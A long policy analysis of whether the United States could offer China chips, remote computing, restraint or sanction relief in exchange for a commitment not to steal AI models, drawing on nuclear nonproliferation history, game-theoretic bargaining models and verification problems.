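After India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, most major nuclear suppliers began to require customers to join nonproliferation agreements in exchange for technology. Case studies of governments' decisions in *Supply to Deny* (Gibbons, 2019) show that the offer of technology helped persuade countries to join the NPT. Egypt, Indonesia and Japan all joined partly to get Western technology. Once a country had joined, it had more to lose if it later decided to build weapons.

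Fuhrmann and Gibbons could both be right, since the technology makes a country more able to break its promise while the conditions attached to it make the country less willing to. The sensible policy for a supplier is to insist on conditions and withhold the few items that lead most directly to a bomb. The United States has had trouble doing this even with allies. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) proposed "buying out" allies' sensitive nuclear programs with large packages of political, economic and military aid, because coercing allies was painful and other suppliers asked for less.

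Competition among suppliers weakens the conditions they can attach to access. Gibbons (2021) found little evidence that Russia and China push their nuclear customers to accept the strictest inspections. Egypt arranged help from both for a reactor at El Dabaa, although it had refused to sign the Additional Protocol, the IAEA's stricter inspection agreement. Access to American AI faces similar competition from China's free models. The closer those models come to the frontier, the less the United States can ask in return for access to its own.

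The NPT is a poor guide to a deal with China in two respects. Inspectors can measure uranium and tell fuel for a power plant from material for a bomb, but a general AI model that helps chemists and programmers can also help weapons designers and hackers. The treaty also mostly restrained countries much weaker than the superpowers. Civilian technology did not persuade China, the rival most like today's trailing state, to give up nuclear weapons. China tested its first bomb in 1964 and joined the treaty only in 1992, as a recognized nuclear power.

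### How China responded to an offer of chips

In December 2025, President Trump cleared Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with the US government taking a quarter of the revenue. The H200 was a generation behind Nvidia's best. The Chinese government then discouraged companies from buying it.

The episode does not show whether Beijing would make a promise about theft in exchange for chips, because Washington had not publicly asked for one. But it suggests that American negotiators could overestimate how much Beijing wants the chips. A government trying to build up its own chipmakers has reason to keep out a better foreign product and to distrust a supplier that Washington can shut off. Beijing may also have been bargaining, since it has consistently wanted the United States to reopen the controls on both chips and chipmaking equipment.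 Equipment would be more valuable to Beijing, and more dangerous for the United States to give, because it would help China make its own chips and end its dependence on foreign ones.

Chinese companies seem keener on American chips than their government is. Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, sold them computing power from data centers in Southeast Asia. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that it is also suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. Negotiators therefore have to consider what the Chinese government would accept separately from what the companies would, because the government would have to call off the spies. Beijing could still see a deal that pleased Alibaba or Moonshot as a threat to self-sufficiency.

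In November 2026 the United States moved to close off Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the rule, which took effect on November 19. Anyone sending advanced chips to a data center, anywhere in the world, now needs a license if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed used in the export rules. About 760 H200s, at roughly 15,800 units each, would reach it. Data centers that already served Chinese companies at this scale have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license.

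The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS (2026), said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing limits. The rule also removed a separate export classification for AI model weights, created in January 2025 by regulations that the Trump administration had already said it would not enforce.

Access to remote computing is one of the few benefits that the leader can withdraw at any time, and the United States has now restricted it without asking for anything in return. Washington could offer to grant licenses again in exchange for a no-theft commitment. Dennis and colleagues describe nearly the same tactic as coercion, in which a leading state restricts technology that would have spread through the market, then offers to ease the restrictions in exchange for concessions. Beijing would probably see the offer as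 coercion too, and might refuse to make a commitment in return for access its companies had until recently.

The Treasury Department directed the writing of the rule with the National Security Council, and its secretary also represents the United States in the AI talks, which might make a trade easier to arrange. Congress could get in the way. The House has passed a bill that would extend export controls to remote access, and ABC News reports that a Senate proposal would let Congress review licenses for selling advanced AI chips to China. Trump seemed torn, saying that he understood both sides and suggesting that his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have delayed restrictions connected with Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing.

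### Does access reward theft?

One argument American critics can make against such deals is that rewarding a thief for stopping encourages theft. China would learn that stealing gets it a better offer, and other countries might start stealing to get similar offers. This is a serious objection to a special deal for China, but it is weaker if the leading power offers the same hosted access or remote computing to any country that promises not to steal and keeps its promise. China would then get only what countries that had never stolen could get, and would lose it by stealing.

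The other argument is that access is itself a way of acquiring technology. New Paradigms Forum's *Competitive Strategy vis-a-vis China* attributes much of the growth of China's nuclear power industry to the systematic acquisition of foreign technology, partly through lawful trade. On this view, China uses its purchases to learn how to build the technology itself.

Over time, access to the leader's technology could help China advance until losing that access would no longer hurt much, and the threat of withdrawing it would no longer deter theft. Offering every customer equal terms would not remove this risk, and its size depends on what the leader provides. A Chinese company that rents computing power learns little about how to make chips, but it can use that power to train better models. A company with hosted access to a model can learn from every answer. Either kind of access could eventually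 weaken the threat.

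## Could the leading state pay with restraint of its own?

Chips and access appeal more to a government that steals to save time or money than to one that steals out of fear. A trailing state may want its rival's technology mainly to keep the rival from getting far enough ahead to dictate terms. It would be unwise to give up that protection for benefits the rival could later withdraw. The leader might do better to offer restraint, which would give the trailing state less to fear.

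### What a trailing state fears

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how AI could give one state a "strategic monopoly" on power. The state might use AI to locate a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers well enough to destroy its nuclear deterrent, or to make a missile shield that leaves the rival unable to strike back.

A lead of a few months could become much larger if AI systems took over AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues consider a case in which this makes research ten times faster. If one state reached that speed six months before its rival, it would make the equivalent of five years of ordinary progress in that time.

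Theft is imperfect insurance because stolen models go out of date and need chips to run, and the leader might improve its security just when the theft matters most. A government that fears for its independence might still prefer it to having no insurance.

### Does theft keep the peace?

A state that expects to fall permanently behind has a reason to attack before it does. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, once proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. *Before parity*, a spring 2026 essay in China Books Review, applies similar reasoning to AI, arguing that the further behind China thinks it is, the more reason it has to sabotage American projects.

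If theft keeps the gap small, the leader has less hope of dominating and the trailing state has less reason to attack. Theft could also lead to serious negotiations sooner because, according to the essay, China probably won't talk credibly about controlling AI until it has comparable capabilities. On this view, an effective no-theft commitment would make the rivalry more dangerous.

Hendrycks and colleagues don't recommend theft, but they would rather superpowers compete in chips and drones than each try to be the only state with capable AI. They also think that security good enough to keep out a superpower would take years to build, drive away foreign researchers and make an attack more likely.

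One objection is that theft leaves the leader less time for safety. A leader that expects to lose its secrets within months gains little by slowing down to test its models. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that safety research and human review use resources that could speed up development, so competition pushes states to neglect them. Before the first nuclear test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race might accept a greater than 10 percent risk of losing control.

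In *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, an article in a Brown University student magazine, Hansen (2026) argues that a law against model theft would give the United States more time to make its models safe. But the United States might not use the time that way. According to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition, Bessent says* (2026), Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A longer lead might make him more willing to add them, or he might try to extend the lead further.

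Theft can also speed up the race. The trailing state skips work it would otherwise have to do, and the leader hurries to build its next model before the last one loses its value.

Finally, theft spreads dangerous models. Each stolen copy gives criminals or terrorists another one to steal, perhaps from a state that guards it less carefully. Hendrycks and colleagues think that publishing a model able to help make weapons of mass destruction could be far worse than losing it to a rival superpower, because nobody can recall a published model. But theft can lead to publication. A joint congressional report released by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) in November concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and Chinese developers publish most of what they build.

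The argument that theft is stabilizing is strongest when the gap is large. Closing a two-year gap might prevent a war, whereas the safety work lost by narrowing a gap from six months to three would probably outweigh the gain in stability. But even a six-month gap could be dangerous if AI systems start to speed up AI research. The trailing state may also reasonably doubt that the leader would use a secure lead for safety.

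### How restraint could make a deal cheaper

The invented example of a failed deal shows what restraint might be worth. The trailing state gained 10 a year by stealing and needed a payment of 10.2 to stop, but the leader would pay only 8.

Suppose now that the trailing state loses 12 a year to the danger of domination and that theft halves the danger. Of the 10 that the trailing state gains by stealing, 6 is then insurance against domination. If the leader's restraint would also halve the danger, it is worth 6 a year to the trailing state. It also reduces the insurance value of theft from 6 to 3, because only half the danger remains, so the total value of theft falls from 10 to 7.

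With the same patience and the same 50 percent chance of detection as before, the trailing state keeps its promise if

7 ≤ 4.5 × (x + 6 − 8)

where x is the payment in goods and 8 is what the state would get each year from mutual theft if the deal collapsed. The smallest payment that works is about 3.6. The leader, which will give up 8 in total, could therefore afford restraint that cost it up to 4.4 a year.

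This assumes that the trailing state would notice at once if the leader stopped restraining itself. If the trailing state had only a 10 percent chance a year of noticing, it could trust the leader only if the leader gave up less than about 2.6 a year by restraining itself. The most useful kinds of restraint are therefore easy to see or require the leader to give up little.

### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

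Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals can already restrain each other by threatening sabotage. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each state watches the others' AI projects. If one state bids for dominance, its rivals disable its project before it succeeds, and a state that expects this has little reason to try.

They rank the possible actions by severity. The mildest is spying on developers' messages, devices and facilities. Next is stealing model weights or secretly spoiling training runs, followed by open cyberattacks on data centers or their power plants, then physical attacks, and finally a wider conflict.

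The proposal depends on spying, because a state cannot threaten a project it doesn't know about. A no-theft commitment could ban stealing model weights but would have to allow spying on a project's progress. Otherwise, each state would have to guess what the other was building and might assume the worst.

It would be difficult to ban stealing methods while allowing spying for security. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone is enough to spy on most AI companies. A spy who reads engineers' messages to learn about a training run will probably also see the methods behind it. The commitment could instead let spies report to their government but forbid the government to pass the methods to its own developers. The 2015 pledge drew a similar line between spying for security and stealing for companies. But neither state could easily check that the other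 was keeping stolen methods from its own developers.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, doubt that the system would stay stable. The system works only while states can see and sabotage each other's projects. They probably can today, because training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, but that could change. Security would also have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists and criminals, yet weak enough to let rival states spy and sabotage. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war under this system as high.

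If automated research speeds up progress tenfold, a state may have only weeks to notice a possible bid for dominance, decide whether it is one, and act. The leader might doubt that the trailing state would risk retaliation on uncertain evidence.

If the threat is credible, though, it gives the trailing state insurance that does not depend on theft. The state could then more easily give up stealing, as long as it kept the threat.

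### Promises about sabotage and spying

The leader could promise not to sabotage its rival's AI projects. It would probably want the same promise in return, and a trailing state that gave up both theft and sabotage would have no insurance left against a bid for dominance. It might accept an agreement that made an exception for such bids, but the two governments would then have to agree on what counts as one.

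The trailing state would also struggle to tell whether the leader was keeping its word. Training runs often go wrong without any interference, so Chinese engineers with a disappointing model might not know whether to blame a software bug or American hackers.

A narrower promise to spare civilian infrastructure would be easier to check. China Books Review suggests that the United States warn China against targeting such infrastructure and promise not to target China's. That would rule out attacks on some of the power plants that supply data centers, and both sides would notice a power outage.

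Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest that states could agree not to fortify their data centers against attack, an idea based on the 1972 treaty that limited American and Soviet missile defenses. The leader would give up little, because an underground data center takes three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and would still be vulnerable to hackers and insiders. China could use satellites to look for large excavations. However, an American president would have trouble explaining to Congress why the country had promised to leave its most valuable computers exposed.

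The United States would probably get little in return for spying less on Chinese laboratories, since Chinese experts showed little interest in such a trade before the 2015 pledge and thought they could not catch the United States cheating. The United States would also resist giving up intelligence that warns it of what China can do. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right, a large reduction in spying could even make both countries less safe.

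Inspection could replace some of the spying. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems might one day examine a laboratory's code on site and report only whether it complies with an agreement. They call the idea speculative. Each government would have to trust that the other had not tampered with the inspecting system.

### The sanctions threats of July 2026

The United States could promise not to sanction Chinese developers who comply with an agreement. The promise would have value because Washington has threatened sanctions. In July 2026, after Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying Claude Fable 5, Bessent warned that Chinese companies could face financial sanctions or a place on the Entity List, the Commerce Department blacklist that restricts access to American technology. A listing could severely limit Moonshot's access to American chips, software and cloud services, according to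 AsiaOne's *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes* (2026). The United States had used the list against Huawei since 2019.

Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot had built an internal platform for large-scale distillation and kept changing its means of access to avoid detection. American officials said they objected only to extraction on a scale that amounted to stealing, not to legitimate distillation. Anthropic's February report had already linked Moonshot to more than 3.4 million interactions with its models, made through hundreds of fraudulent accounts. If accurate, the report is good evidence that Moonshot used Anthropic's models heavily. But it came four months before Anthropic released Fable 5, so it doesn't show that Moonshot copied that model, and the number of interactions is a poor measure of how much they helped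 Moonshot.

China's commerce ministry replied on July 27 that the accusations had no basis in fact or law. It called the threats "AI hegemonism" and promised "all necessary measures" if the United States harmed Chinese interests. The ministry argued that Chinese and American companies were releasing models at about the same time and that some Chinese models had already reached the frontier. It also said that many American companies distilled Chinese models, and that nearly 200 American startups had asked Washington not to restrict access to China's open models, according to Xinhua's *Китай призвал США прекратить угрожать санкциями китайским ИИ-компаниям* (2026). China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026) reports that the ministry accused the United States of a double standard but asked for more dialogue on AI.

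As with Kimi K3, similar release dates don't rule out learning from older American models. The charge of a double standard is partly fair if American companies distill Chinese models. But the American complaint is largely about false accounts and evasion, and nobody needs those to copy a published model.

By mid-October the United States had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Anthropic had meanwhile made its models harder to distill, partly by stopping users from editing the record of a conversation to draw out the model's reasoning. The threat of US action remained, as the House Homeland Security Committee's report recommended penalizing illicit extraction in November.

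### Is dropping a threat a concession?

Americans who see sanctions as a fair response to theft would regard a promise not to use them as a concession. The Chinese government, which considers the sanctions unjustified, would say it owes nothing for their removal. Xiao expresses a broader Chinese concern that governments are using security to justify excluding competitors.

The two governments can bargain without settling who is right. If China expects to face sanctions unless it signs an agreement, it has a reason to sign. But if it makes a promise to escape one threat, Washington may learn that threats work and make more, and China has to take that into account.

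A promise to spare compliant developers also helps make the threat effective. If Moonshot expects to be put on the Entity List whatever it does, the threat gives it no reason to stop copying. The United States gives up nothing by making this promise unless it wants to hold back Chinese developers for other reasons, which it apparently does. The new limits on remote computing apply to companies headquartered in China whether or not they have stolen anything. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A promise that covered only sanctions would not protect a compliant company from that loss.

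China could easily see whether the United States was keeping such a promise, because the Entity List is public. Deciding which developers had complied would be harder. The United States could agree to show China its evidence and allow time for a reply before it sanctioned anyone, but its intelligence agencies would not want to reveal how they got it. Congress might also object to protecting companies that it believes have already stolen American technology.

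### Limits on military use

Military limits would address the trailing state's fear most directly. The November agreement between Trump and Xi to keep humans involved in military decisions may prevent some accidents, but it does little to remove the trailing state's need for insurance. Even if a human approved every attack, AI could still let one side find all of the other's submarines.

A more reassuring promise would forbid the use of AI to track nuclear submarines and missile launchers. China would have more to gain from it, since its nuclear arsenal is much smaller than America's. But China could not check whether the United States was complying, because the tracking would happen on classified systems, with software that also has permitted uses. The United States would be unlikely to agree anyway, since finding an enemy's weapons is one of the main things its armed forces would want from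 AI.

An essay in China Books Review proposes a limit on timing. When a new model is far enough ahead of existing ones to cross an agreed threshold, its owner would observe a "defensive catch-up period", and China would do the same if one of its models took the lead. The proposal followed the announcement of Mythos, an Anthropic model that is exceptionally good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic had limited access to selected institutions so that they could repair their systems first. China would benefit from those repairs too, because it uses much of the same software. The essay also suggests Anthropic's engineers could use Mythos to test the code of some important Chinese companies in exchange for Chinese restraint.

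The leader might accept such a delay, since Anthropic had chosen to limit access even without an agreement. The trailing state could see when the model went on sale and whether software companies were releasing fixes, but not whether American intelligence agencies were already secretly using the model.

### Openness about capabilities

If the trailing state steals partly to find out what its rival can do, the leader could share that information voluntarily. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September does a little of this. The American and Chinese texts, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes, describe the channel in nearly the same words. But a government would learn from it only that something has gone wrong. To reassure China, the United States would have to share the results of tests on unreleased models, or give notice before very large training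 runs. It could also let Chinese experts test a model on American servers, with a limit on questions too low for useful distillation.

The leader could understate its results or leave out its best model. China would have some ways to catch this. If a company released a model much better than its recently reported test results, China would have reason to doubt the reports. China could also look for undeclared data centers by satellite and ask what they were for. A secret military model running in a known data center would be much harder to discover.

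Washington might accept openness more readily than most other kinds of restraint. At the November summit in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Exchanging test results with China would not require American laboratories to slow down. But China would have to share its results too, and it might not want to show how far behind it was.

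An honest report could also make the trailing state more afraid. If it showed that the leader's unreleased models were far better than its public ones, it would confirm that the trailing state needed insurance. If they were only slightly better, the report would reassure the trailing state and give it less reason to steal.

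## Would either side keep such a bargain?

Trading chips, access or restraint for a promise not to steal works only while both governments still want the exchange. Once the trailing state has what it was offered, it can go back to stealing. If the leading state pulls far ahead, it may stop caring whether its rival steals and stop providing what it offered. Both sides therefore face a commitment problem, and each may refuse a good deal today because it expects the other to break it later.

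### Who goes first

Suppose the United States delivered a large shipment of advanced chips in return for China's promise not to steal from it for five years. China would keep the chips even if it broke the promise, so its only reason not to steal would be the hope of another deal. If China had to go five years without stealing first, the United States could then refuse to deliver the chips.

Installments reduce both risks, because each side can lose only one installment before it notices and stops. Aarne and Petrie similarly think the most stable agreement to limit AI development is the one that gives the first defector the smallest increase in its chance of winning the race. A monthly allowance of remote computing gives a defector much less than a warehouse full of chips.

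Installments work less well if the deal loses its value to one side over time. For example, a leader that automated AI research first might soon be so far ahead that theft hardly threatened it. It would then pay less, or nothing. A trailing state that expected this would have reason to steal while theft could still help it.

Keeping the promise could weaken the trailing state's position. In the scenario Gan uses, a follower six months behind initially gets about 81 percent of its progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader, and the rest from its own research. The figure comes from the scenario's assumptions, not measurement, and the spread includes lawful learning as well as theft. But a state that depended so heavily on its rival would fall further behind if it stopped stealing, and its threat to leave the deal would worry the leader less each year.

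### A pact to share older knowledge

Stafford and Trager built their 2022 model around this problem. Two states each start with a stock of AI knowledge, measured in units, and the leader starts with more. In every period, each state decides whether to do research, which costs 1. Research has a fixed chance of producing a discovery, which adds one unit to that state's stock.

The race ends when a state reaches "transformative AI", a breakthrough that comes at some unknown level of knowledge. Each advance beyond the current frontier has the same chance of being decisive. Research can also cause accidents, which hurt both states equally, but knowledge that the leader hands over carries no such risk.

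A unit that only the leader has is worth α to it in every period. Once both states have the unit, each gets α/2. The leader therefore loses exactly as much by sharing as the trailing state gains. After the breakthrough, the winner gains τ in every later period and the other state loses κ.

Under the pact, the trailing state does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the trailing state one of its older discoveries, which keeps the gap between them constant. The leader doesn't have to share anything when it discovers transformative AI itself. If the leader otherwise fails to share, or the trailing state does any research, the pact ends for good and both race, a punishment game theorists call a grim trigger.

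Under the bargain, the leader is certain to reach transformative AI first, and the trailing state gets a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research. Both suffer fewer accidents, because only one of them is trying out new technology.

### Why only one gap works

In Stafford and Trager's example, a payoff in the next period counts for 0.95 of one today, and a state that does research has a 40 percent chance of a discovery. Losing lowers a state's payoff by 4 (κ), and winning raises it by 1 (τ). Both states keep the pact only if the gap between them is 2 units. The trailing state breaks it at a gap of 1, and the leader breaks it at a gap of 3 or more.

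The values below show what each side is weighing. They come from solving the model with the paper's remaining numbers: α is 0.9, an advance has a 10 percent chance of being the decisive one, and each state's research causes expected accident damage of 0.25 a period. They are present values and leave out the knowledge both states start with.

| Gap | Trailing state's value from the pact | Trailing state's value from racing | What the leader would lose by ending the pact | What the leader would gain by withholding a unit | Who breaks the pact? |
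|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.4 | 1.7 | 11.7 | 8.6 | Trailing state |
| 2 | −2.4 | −4.7 | 9.3 | 8.6 | Neither |
| 3 | −2.4 | −8.2 | 8.1 | 8.6 | Leader |

The pact has negative value for the trailing state, which expects to lose the race eventually. If both states raced at a gap of 1, however, the trailing state would have about a 35 percent chance of winning, which is too good to give up. Its chance falls to 24 percent at a gap of 2 and 17 percent at a gap of 3.

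The leader's temptation to stop sharing is the same at every gap, because a unit it keeps to itself always earns it an extra 0.45 a period forever, worth about 8.6 today. Its fear of a race changes with the gap, and at a gap of 3 that fear is no longer strong enough to keep it sharing.

When Stafford and Trager reduce the harm of losing from 4 to 1, the pact fails at every gap. The trailing state would accept it at any gap, because letting the leader win is less harmful, but the leader also has less to fear from a race. Even at a gap of 1, ending the pact would reduce the leader's payoff by only about 7.4, less than it gains by withholding a unit. Making defeat worse can therefore make cooperation easier, because the leader then fears even a rival that is some way behind.

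The gap of 2 means two discoveries, not two months. At a 40 percent chance of discovery per period, the leader needs five periods on average to make two discoveries. The workable gap is therefore five years if a period is a year, or 15 months if it is a quarter. With quarterly periods, though, both governments must be quite impatient, valuing a payoff a year away at about 81 percent of one today.

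### Why a cash deal can unravel

Stafford and Trager also consider a deal in which the leader pays money. The trailing state still stops its research but receives money instead of knowledge, so every discovery the leader makes widens the gap. In their example, five discoveries would widen the gap from 2 to 7 and cut the trailing state's chance of winning a race from 24 percent to about 4 percent. The leader would also become less willing to pay.

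In some versions of the model, a state that falls far enough behind gives up racing even if nobody pays it. Suppose this happens at a gap of 10. The leader has no reason to pay once the gap reaches 10. At 9, the trailing state knows that the payments are about to stop, so it prefers to race while it still has some chance. A leader that expects this won't pay at 8. The same reasoning applies at each smaller gap, back to the first payment, so the two never make a deal.

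Sharing knowledge avoids this, because the trailing state's threat to resume racing is as strong after ten years as on the first day.

Cash deals can hold. If discoveries are rare, the payments may last so long that the trailing state has no reason to quit early, and Stafford and Trager find some cases in which only a cash deal works. Sharing has the clearest advantage when ordinary advances come quickly and transformative AI is still far off. Ordinary advances have come quickly in recent years, but nobody can be confident that transformative AI is far off.

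Hosted access has much the same weakness as cash, since the trailing state learns little from it about building models unless the leader tolerates distillation. Remote computing is more like shared knowledge, because a trailing state that trains its own models on rented chips keeps the engineers and experience it would need to compete if the leader stopped supplying them.

### Cheating in secret

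The basic model assumes that each state sees what the other does. Stafford and Trager drop this assumption in two extensions. In the first, Hidden Research, the trailing state can do research in secret. If it is lucky, it reaches transformative AI first, and if not, it still receives the leader's older knowledge. But using its discoveries openly would expose the secret research, and so would an accident.

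For some parameter values in the model, the trailing state would gain from secret research, so the leader refuses to share from the start. For others, the trailing state keeps its promise even though the leader cannot check, perhaps because it expects the breakthrough to take a very long time or fears the accidents its own research would cause. Some trailing states would keep the pact even with no risk of getting caught, because research costs money and they receive the leader's older knowledge anyway.

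In the second extension, Hidden Discoveries, the trailing state can't see whether the leader has discovered anything, so it can't demand an old unit for each new one. Instead, the leader hands over one unit on a fixed schedule. This can work if discoveries are not too rare or too frequent, their value is neither too high nor too low, and each has only a small chance of producing transformative AI.

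But the schedule can also make the pact collapse when neither side has cheated. An unlucky leader may make no discoveries for several periods while it continues to hand over units, until it has nothing left that the trailing state lacks. When it misses the next delivery, the trailing state can't tell whether the leader is unlucky or cheating.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that face a moderate shared risk hold back only if hidden AI models become public quickly enough. If the risk is high, they hold back however long they can hide their models, because each firm is afraid to race even in secret.

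### What theft would change

Stafford and Trager's model does not include theft. In the model, the trailing state gives up research, which China would almost certainly refuse to do. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about a no-theft commitment.

Adding theft to Stafford and Trager's example gives a rough idea of which of their results would still hold. They did not make these calculations, which also depend on all the assumptions of their model. Suppose that while the trailing state is behind, spying raises its chance of gaining a unit in each period of a race from 40 to 45 percent. Suppose also that stolen knowledge causes no accidents and that the pact forbids both research and theft.

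When theft is possible, the leader has less leverage over the trailing state, which finds racing more attractive. The trailing state therefore breaks the pact at a gap of 2 and keeps it only at 3 or more. Without theft, the leader would break the pact at a gap of 3, hoping to pull far ahead. It now prefers to keep sharing at every gap, because the trailing state could respond by stealing whatever it withheld.

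Only a small amount of theft has this mixed effect. If spying raises the trailing state's chance above about 51 percent, that state rejects the pact at every gap. The leader could still get it to agree by offering more. At 60 percent and a gap of 3, the leader would have to add a payment of about 1.1 a period, slightly more than a research program costs, and would be willing to pay up to about 1.4.

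A promise that forbids theft but lets both states keep racing works much less well than the original pact. With the same 60 percent and a gap of 2, the trailing state would lose about 15 by giving up theft and the leader would gain only about 12, so no payment could satisfy both. In this model, a stolen unit takes from the leader exactly what it gives the thief, so a ban on theft saves nothing that the two could share. The original pact gives them something to share because the trailing state stops paying for research and causing accidents.

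This is a serious obstacle to a no-theft commitment, though probably a smaller one in reality than in the model. The American victims that Kao and Tadepalli studied may have lost more than China gained. Both states also spend money on spying and security, and some of that spending would end if the theft stopped. If theft wastes enough, even a promise limited to theft would create gains for the two sides to share.

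Theft might also keep a cash deal from unravelling. The deal starts to unravel when the trailing state would give up the race without being paid. Stealing takes few resources, so a state that could steal effectively might never reach that point, and the leader would have a reason to keep paying it even when far ahead. But the backward East German industries gained little from stolen documents. If AI resembles them, the threat of theft also fades once the gap is wide enough, and the leader can stop paying.

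### Inspections that reveal what they protect

Perfect monitoring would solve part of the commitment problem, since neither side could cheat for long. Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* why states so often refuse it. An inspector who can see enough to rule out cheating may also see enough to help his own side win a war. A deal therefore needs enough inspection to reveal cheating without endangering the inspected state, and sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions.

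They model two states, one of which might secretly arm. Without inspectors, a deal is possible if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

Here δ is the weight on the next period, λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in one period, and τ is the chance that the other state detects a failed attempt. S is what the two states jointly gain from a deal. W is what the cheat could get from a conflict once armed, V is what it gets if the deal collapses, and k is the cost of trying to arm. The left side is the most the cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

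Theft is harder to deter than this formula implies. Coe and Vaynman assume that a state that succeeds in arming reveals it at once to gain bargaining power, so it loses the benefits of the deal whether it succeeds or is caught trying. A thief usually wants to hide its success. If an attempt has a 30 percent chance of succeeding and the other side detects 20 percent of failures, an arming state loses the benefits 44 percent of the time. A thief whose successes are detected as often as its failures loses them only 20 percent of the time.

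Whether rival states can agree on arms limits depends heavily on what they are limiting. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships, because these took years to build and spies and reporters could see the work. They could not agree to limit aircraft or armies. Inspections would have worked, as they had in defeated Germany, but Britain feared that inspectors would discover how few supplies it had.

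In Iraq, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the Special Security Office, which had the job of hiding weapons programs and also guarded Saddam's life. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996, but it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections, which American officials took as a sign of guilt.

A no-theft commitment resembles the Iraqi case in one respect. The people who know whether a state is stealing are its spies, and no government would let foreign inspectors question them. Inspecting laboratories is not much easier. To find out whether a Chinese developer was using a stolen American method, an inspector would have to read its training code, and would learn any methods the developer had invented itself. The inspector would also need to know the secret American method to recognize it.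 If China then got access to the inspector's notes, it would learn the method through an inspection meant to prevent its theft.

A ban on theft is easier to monitor than a limit on battleships in one respect, because a theft takes place at least partly on the victim's own machines or among its own staff. The victim can look for it there without foreign inspectors and without exposing anything to the other side. This monitoring is most likely to catch someone copying large weights files, and least likely to catch an engineer who remembers a good idea. When it does detect a break-in, it tends not to prove who ordered it.

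When inspection is necessary, the parties can sometimes limit what it reveals. In the early 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how to verify a ban on medium-range missiles. Washington had proposed letting inspectors go anywhere at any time, then realized that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own factories. The 1987 treaty used a sensor at a missile plant that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others.

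*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check how a state uses large numbers of AI chips in data centers without exposing its models, data and code to theft. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programs, staff interviews, and ordinary intelligence work.

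These methods were designed for rules on building and using AI, but one of them could help detect theft. If a developer had to show that each large model came from a declared training run, it would struggle to explain a model whose weights it had stolen. The check would be much less useful against stolen methods, since a model trained with a stolen method does come from the declared run. It would also miss small operations. Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of chips for months, and an intelligence agency might run a stolen model on far fewer.

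Much of the technology for checking compliance does not exist yet. Baker and colleagues think determined states could get around the technical checks until engineers make substantial progress, but that whistleblower programs and interviews could start with little preparation. These may be the right place to start for detecting theft, because running a stolen model takes engineers, and some of them will know where it came from. It is unclear whether a Chinese or American engineer would dare to report it.

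Some models of AI agreements are also too optimistic because they leave out the harm from exposing secrets. Gan, for instance, counts only the resources that monitoring uses up. Halving that amount extends his mutual pause from month 18.9 to month 31.8, and doubling it makes the agreement impossible from the start. If inspections also gave away valuable secrets, the real loss from monitoring could easily be more than twice what Gan assumes.

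### Who can promise on behalf of a state

These models also assume that a state's preferences never change. The interwar naval treaties lasted only until political changes in Germany and Japan led both to abandon their limits in the 1930s.

The United States decided to let China buy Nvidia's H200 chips, and less than a year later it issued a rule restricting Chinese companies' use of such chips abroad. A Chinese negotiator should therefore value a promised ten-year supply of American computing at less than ten times a one-year supply, because the policy could change again. A treaty approved by the Senate would be harder for the United States to abandon than a presidential promise, but it would also be much harder to obtain.

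Xi has no term limit, so his promise might last longer. But he has trouble controlling his own agencies, as the military's hacking before the 2015 pledge suggests. A leader who wanted to keep a no-theft promise would have to order one of his agencies to stop doing what it does best, and then find out whether it had obeyed.

Agencies may also resist monitoring for reasons of their own. Coe and Vaynman describe how Soviet political leaders accepted inspectors once they came to believe that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Coe and Vaynman think that hawks block agreements largely because inspections strict enough to satisfy them would expose too much, which would make better monitoring technology the best answer to domestic opposition. It would do less to win over American politicians who object to giving China anything, however well it behaves.

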